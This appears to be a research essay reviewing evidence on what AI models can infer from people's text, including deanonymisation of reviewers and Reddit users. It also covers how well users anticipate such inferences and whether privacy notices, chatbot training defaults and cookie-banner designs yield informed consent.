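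In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000. When they set their system to leave out uncertain matches so that 99% of the matches it gave were right, it still matched 45% of the profiles. An older statistical method matched 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts probably take less care to stay anonymous than people who have something to hide. The test also assumed that every person had an account to find. Suppose a system correctly names half of the people who have a match, and wrongly names someone for 1% of those who have none. If only 100 of 10,000 people have a match, it will produce 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones.

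Lermen and colleagues tried to allow for this in a separate test on Reddit users. They estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a cautious system could find 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its answers correct. This estimate is shaky because the system would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

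In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, although a username does not by itself reveal a person's identity.

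These averages combine very different results for different people. The model identified who wrote 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there. In fiction, it recognised every author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those without a profile there. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported a similar pattern in informal tests of an earlier Claude model, which recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages but failed with people who had not published under their own names.

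Some of this success comes from linking topics to the people who work on them. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a research paper and asked for two people who worked on that topic. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When given the full text and asked to name the author, the model was right 76% of the time. The comparison used only 34 papers, but it suggests that a specialist's subject, and not only her style, can reveal who she is.

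A model probably could not recognise the woman with the rash if she has only ever written private messages, but an anonymous post about lupus might be easier to trace if she has kept a hiking blog under her own name since 2012. Rewriting the post with AI would only partly protect her. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, AI rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%.

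### What people expect

The most direct test of people's foresight is *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), which showed 240 American adults short texts and asked how likely a language model was to infer each of eight traits, such as age, occupation or relationship status. Each text revealed one of the traits, but participants did not know this. Each participant judged four texts after a practice round.

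On average, participants recognised the revealed trait 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five answers counted as a "yes". Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). 8% of them recognised the trait in all four texts, and 14% missed it every time. People who used chatbots daily did no better than those who rarely used them.

That score doesn't count false alarms, so a participant who answered "very likely" to every question would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that also gave credit for ruling out the other seven traits. The average was 0.58. They compared this with 0.40 for random answers, but anyone who answered "likely" to everything, or "unlikely" to everything, would have scored 0.50. Participants knew only a little about what the texts revealed.

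Even when Wang and colleagues told participants which trait a model could infer from a text, only 28% of the participants' attempts to rewrite the text hid the trait, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One text said that people showed the writer more respect for driving them around, from which the model had inferred that he was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving them "rides", which left the clue in place. Removing or generalising the revealing detail worked better than rephrasing the sentence.

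The experiment had several weaknesses. Participants judged synthetic online comments, and people may know more about what their own messages reveal, or care more about getting it right. Some of the "inferences" were also close to plain statements. For example, participants were supposed to notice that someone who wrote "MBA felt right" had a business degree. The result is more worrying because participants did so poorly even with such material, although some may have misunderstood what the survey meant by inference.

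Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model inferred from their conversations. They rated 215 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves and half the software had picked as especially sensitive. They considered 77% accurate. This figure may be too high, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves as true.

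Most participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and surprise was an important reason. Participants rated their comfort with intrusive inferences at 3.2 on average when they had expected them, and at 1.7 when the inferences surprised them. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the software suggested, based on her conversations, that she might be socially isolated.

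The demonstration therefore showed participants inferences they had not foreseen, but it would not necessarily make them share less, and curiosity might lead some to share more. Neither experiment followed participants afterwards to see whether they guessed better or changed what they told a chatbot. Both studies used text, so they do not show whether people are better at predicting what AI will infer from their photographs.

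Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 for the chatbot company using it to improve its answers, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside apps acting on the participants' behalf. These averages are weak evidence about the general public, because there were only 18 participants, all willing to upload their chat histories. But the gap suggests people can have clear preferences about recipients and purposes even if they cannot predict what a message reveals.

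### What companies are known to infer

A model's ability to infer depression does not show that any chatbot company uses models to infer it. A chatbot remembering the woman's night shifts does not show this either because, as Monteiro and colleagues point out, memory only stores what a user said.

Companies disclose more about how they reuse conversations than about what they infer from them. King and Saade (2026) report in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that six large American developers used customers' chats for training by default, and that at least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out. Meta uses chatbot conversations to target advertising on its social networks. In March 2026, OpenAI was testing adverts that used the conversation as context. The phrase "uses chat data for advertising" could describe showing an advert for running shoes beside a question about running, or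 estimating the user's income, which requires much more inference.

When Meta announced its policy in 2025, it said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show adverts. An exclusion by topic would cover the woman's question about lupus, but it might not cover a later chat about night shifts and cancelled plans, even if software could infer something about her health from it.

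In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users were under 18, partly from the times of day they were active. It announced this publicly and let adults wrongly classified as minors correct the mistake by verifying their age. By contrast, King and Saade list as an open question whether companies could use chatbot memory to build behavioural profiles or infer someone's psychological state. Outsiders cannot tell how common such profiling is without access to the companies' systems.

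### What a notice could and could not tell people

For inferences a company already makes, the problem is mostly that people lack information. OpenAI could explain in one sentence that it estimates users' ages from the times of day they are active, so users would not have to guess. A chatbot company that estimates mood could also tell users that it does this and who receives the estimates. Those facts mattered most to Monteiro's participants.

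A general warning that "we may draw inferences from your messages" would achieve much less. Wang's participants knew the survey was about inferences and still did little better than chance. Showing people what has been inferred about them is more informative, but the software first needs their data. Monteiro's participants had to upload their conversation histories before seeing what could be inferred from them. The privacy agent that Wei and colleagues propose could avoid the upload by running on the user's own device.

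Notice cannot fully inform people about inferences that AI cannot yet make. The reviewers for the 2020 conference could reasonably have expected to remain anonymous if the organisers kept their names secret, because no model available then could have named them from a single review. Six years later, a model could name the reviewer in more than half of cases, partly because many reviewers had published so much else. The organisers could have warned reviewers that future software might identify them, but nobody could have told them how likely this was, which of them it would affect or who would use the software.

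Even a warning about what AI can do now can quickly become outdated. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, identified the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified the account behind 31%. A notice can therefore support informed consent to the inferences it lists, provided the consent covers only those and the company has to ask again before making others.

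## Evidence on whether people read, understand and freely choose

Notice and consent works only if people read what a company tells them, understand it and choose without undue pressure. Researchers have been testing whether they do on websites and cookie banners for almost twenty years. Research on chatbots is newer and uses smaller samples.

### How long the reading takes, and who does it

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of how long it would take to read the privacy policies people encounter online. A typical policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The paper estimates that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours. Solove quotes the 201 hours given in the paper's conclusion,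 but that figure does not follow from the inputs, and the paper's own tables give 244.

The number of sites is the weakest input, because McDonald and Cranor extrapolated it from data for a single month. People also don't need to read every word. Participants in an online test took about six minutes to find one basic fact in a policy. At that speed the yearly total falls to 154 hours, still about 25 minutes a day.

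Hardly anyone spends the time needed to read a privacy policy. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. NameDrop's terms of service allowed it to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 98% of participants missed these clauses.

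No participant was at risk of losing a child, and people in a university study may trust the researchers more than they would trust a company. But the result was not limited to one group. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 people over 50 in *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". According to YFile, York University's news site, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it.

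Privacy policies have become longer since 2008. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, lists studies that found average lengths from 1,522 to 3,057 words and reports a substantial increase over time. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies. The policies averaged 3,346 words, which the researchers calculate is about 54% longer than software policies in 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because policies for popular software already averaged about 3,200 words in 2018.

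The language is a bigger problem than the length. By 2025, the median AI policy required the reading skills of someone near the end of a university degree. About three quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", only slightly more than in ordinary software policies.

The average AI policy takes about 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who uses two chatbots could read both policies in less than half an hour, so the argument that people face too many policies to read is weaker for chatbots than for websites. But reading the main policy is often not enough, because companies put important details in other documents.

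### What AI developers' policies leave out

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from six American AI developers, including privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages. They concluded that all six appear to train models on users' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

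| Developer | Way to opt out of training | What else the documents revealed or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None described | Nothing on whether it removes personal details before training |
| Anthropic | Yes | It trained only on the chats of users who opted in until September 2025 |
| Google | Unclear: the paper's text finds no clear route, but its table lists one | Human reviewers may read chats |
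| Meta | No clear route | It may also train on public posts, photos and captions |
| Microsoft | Yes | It removes names, phone numbers and sensitive data before training |
| OpenAI | Yes | Users have to consult at least six documents for the full picture |

These terms date from May 2025, except for Anthropic's later change. King and Saade described the same default in 2026, but developers often revise their policies, and several did so during the study.

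None of the policies explained in detail how the company stores chats or when it separates them from the user's identity. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 without making clear whether they trained on teenagers' chats. Only Google and OpenAI discussed human reviewers in the documents, although contractors for Meta have told reporters that they regularly saw chats containing identifying information.

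If the woman with the rash had read everything these companies published, she could usually have learned that they might train on her message. Only Microsoft disclosed that it tries to remove sensitive details first, though other developers may do the same without mentioning it.

Changes to a policy can also be hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI once stated in its policy that it might analyse users' "general behavior and characteristics", then dropped the passage from a later version. A reader who noticed the change could not tell whether OpenAI had stopped the analysis or only stopped mentioning it.

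### Whether users know about the training

Meta's European users received a notice before the company began training on their public posts in May 2025. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, conducted a few months later. noyb commissioned the survey from the Gallup Institute while considering a class action against Meta. Of the users surveyed, 27% had not heard of Meta's plans. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Of all those surveyed, 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data.

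People forget emails they have seen, so these figures may understate how many users noticed the message. The 93% who did not say they wanted the training may include people who didn't care either way, as well as people who objected. noyb also applied the German results to all of Meta's EU users, who may have heard more or less about the plans than Germans had.

More than a quarter of users knew nothing about the training, despite a court case and heavy press coverage. As noyb points out, awareness is probably even lower among users of companies that attract less attention.

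Surveys of chatbot users suggest that many also misunderstand the controls. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, studied British users' awareness, behaviour and concerns. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users, apparently this one, in which many misunderstood what happens when they opt out of training or ask for deletion. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *It's a Fair Game*, interviewed 19 users and found that wrong ideas about how chatbots work limited their awareness of the privacy risks.

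*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people who used chatbots for emotional support about privacy controls. Their most common concern about the training opt-out was that they did not understand how training works. They were also less willing to use a chatbot that offered this control than one that let them delete conversations. Some felt betrayed, perhaps because an opt-out reveals that the company would otherwise train on their conversations. If so, developers have a commercial reason not to advertise the setting.

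### How banner design changes the answer

The best evidence on free choice comes from cookie banners, because researchers can change one feature at a time and count how many people agree. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. When all the boxes started unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors actively agreed to let third parties use their data. Many of the others ignored the banner, so the result doesn't show how many had decided to refuse.

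In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues used a browser extension to show 40 participants different consent notices as they browsed. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page had no button for refusing everything. The sample was small, but *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, reports a similar increase of 20 to 30 points from two studies and concludes that no other design choice matters as much.

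| Change to the banner | Effect on consent |
|---|---|
| Moving "reject all" off the first page | Up by 20 to 30 percentage points |
| Listing purposes or companies on the first page | Down by 8 to 20 points in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues |
| Ticking boxes in advance or highlighting "accept" | Large increase in the experiment by Utz and colleagues |
| Covering the whole page instead of part of it | No clear effect |
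| Changing button labels, or warning that refusal will make the site work less well | Usually no clear effect |

*Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86% of those with a "reject" option still used visual emphasis to steer people towards accepting.

Removing design tricks from cookie banners does not always change what people choose. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested banners on eight invented news websites, one for each possible combination of three tricks: a preselected answer, a coloured "agree" button and a hidden way to refuse. Most participants agreed whatever the design, even on the site that used none of the tricks. A second experiment used the same techniques to favour refusal, and more people refused.

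Habit may explain the first result. After years of clicking "agree" to get rid of banners, people may do the same with a fair one. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that if people accept automatically, the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how manipulative a banner is. An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot show whether people would lose the habit if every website used fair banners.

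### What defaults do to AI training

Few people seem to opt out of AI training. In the survey of 211 chatbot users cited by Tao and colleagues, 7% had done so. In the emotional support study, 14% of participants who were shown the training opt-out had used it in emotional support conversations. The higher figure may reflect more sensitive conversations, but the studies had different participants and questions.

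A low opt-out rate does not show that the remaining users agree to the training. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites research showing that many ChatGPT users don't know the option exists or don't understand it. OpenAI calls the setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues think is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing. The banner experiments suggest that wording matters less than the default, but none tested an appeal to help other people.

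When Anthropic changed its default on training in 2025, existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to "on". This design resembles the banners that produce high rates of consent. Anthropic has the data to measure how much the default mattered, by comparing the share of users who allowed training before and after the change.

The closest large-scale comparison for chatbots is Apple's tracking prompt, which cut the share of traffic that advertisers could track by about 45 percentage points. Chatbot users might respond differently, because they may like the idea of improving a product they use, while the benefits of being tracked by advertisers are less obvious. Still, the drop suggests that people's continued use of an app is weak evidence of whether they would consent if asked.

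The surveys give a similar impression. If 7% of chatbot users opt out, a company that trains by default can use the conversations of the other 93%. If only 7% of people want their data used, as in noyb's survey, a company that requires users to opt in might get data from even fewer, because some willing users would never find the setting. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, and public posts differ from private chats, so the true gap may be much smaller. But preferences alone would hardly explain such a large difference.

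### Whether being asked makes a use acceptable

Consent may matter to people even if they give it carelessly. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested this with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied seven factors at random:

- who received the conversations
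- where the recipient was based
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had been asked for consent, only informed, or not informed
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying details had been removed

Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The average was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50.

| Change to the scenario | Change in approval, in points out of 100 |
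|---|---|
| The user is not informed, instead of being asked for consent in advance | −4.15 |
| The user is informed, instead of being asked for consent in advance | −0.37, not statistically significant |
| Identifying details remain in the conversations | −2.03 |
| The conversations are not anonymised | −1.36 |
| The purpose is fighting terrorism, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −1.41, not statistically significant |
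| The recipient is a big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.28, not statistically significant |

The last two rows show the largest differences Tran and colleagues found for purpose and recipient. Leaving people uninformed reduced approval about three times as much as either, but the effect was still small, at 4 points out of 100. Even when a scenario included a request for consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details, the model's baseline rating was only about 41, so asking first did not make participants comfortable with sharing.

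The most surprising result is that informing people worked about as well as asking for their consent. This suggests that people mainly object to secrecy and care less about having a veto, but the wording of the scenarios weakens that conclusion. The scenarios said that users "were asked for consent" but never that they had agreed, so some participants may have imagined refusing and having their conversations shared anyway.

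The finding on recipients also conflicts with the interviews by Monteiro and colleagues. Their 18 participants judged real inferences about themselves, and were much more comfortable with the chatbot company using an inference than with advertisers using it. Tran's participants, by contrast, read 30 nearly identical paragraphs and may have stopped noticing whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurer. I would not conclude from either study alone that purposes and recipients are unimportant.

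### Reasons to abolish consent and reasons to redesign it

The evidence on reading is the best support for relying less on consent. People of different ages skip policies, which is sensible when reading them all would take hours each week. HIIG's *The Consent Fallacy* (2023) makes the same comparison with safety rules as Solove. If hardly anyone reads a notice, something other than the notice has to protect the people who skip it.

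This argument supports legal limits that apply whatever people click. It does not show that people should lose the right to refuse, or that a company should be free to train on people's chats without asking. The patient with the rare disease and the woman with the rash may both have clear wishes about whether their chats are used for training, even if neither has read a privacy policy.

Defenders of consent can reply that bad design explains much of the failure. In the University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017), Florian Schaub, who worked on the German banner experiments, said that current policies are surprisingly bad at informing people but that clearer ones are possible. Companies write the policies, choose the defaults and benefit when people agree. It seems unreasonable to blame users for not caring about privacy when hiding a button changes the answers of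 a fifth or more of them.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tried a chatbot panel that appears when someone is about to send a message containing details such as a name or phone number. It offers to disguise those details and links to the training opt-out. People see these options when they have a decision to make, without having to look for a policy. The study had only ten participants, all computer science students, so it can suggest improvements but cannot show how many ordinary users would benefit.

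Putting "reject" beside "accept" and leaving AI training off until someone turns it on would prevent a lot of unwanted data use without requiring people to read more. It is less clear that these changes would make agreement more meaningful. If a coloured button or a default can move people in either direction, many of them probably had no settled view, and a better banner would not give them one. Leaving training off is still the safer default, because a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken agreement.

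A more direct test would give new chatbot users one plain sentence about training, randomly set the switch to on or off, and ask them a month later what their setting was and whether they wanted to keep it. If most people knew their setting and had chosen it deliberately, the main problem would be how companies ask now. If they had forgotten it, or wanted to keep whichever setting they were given, better design would have reduced the pressure on them without producing much informed consent.
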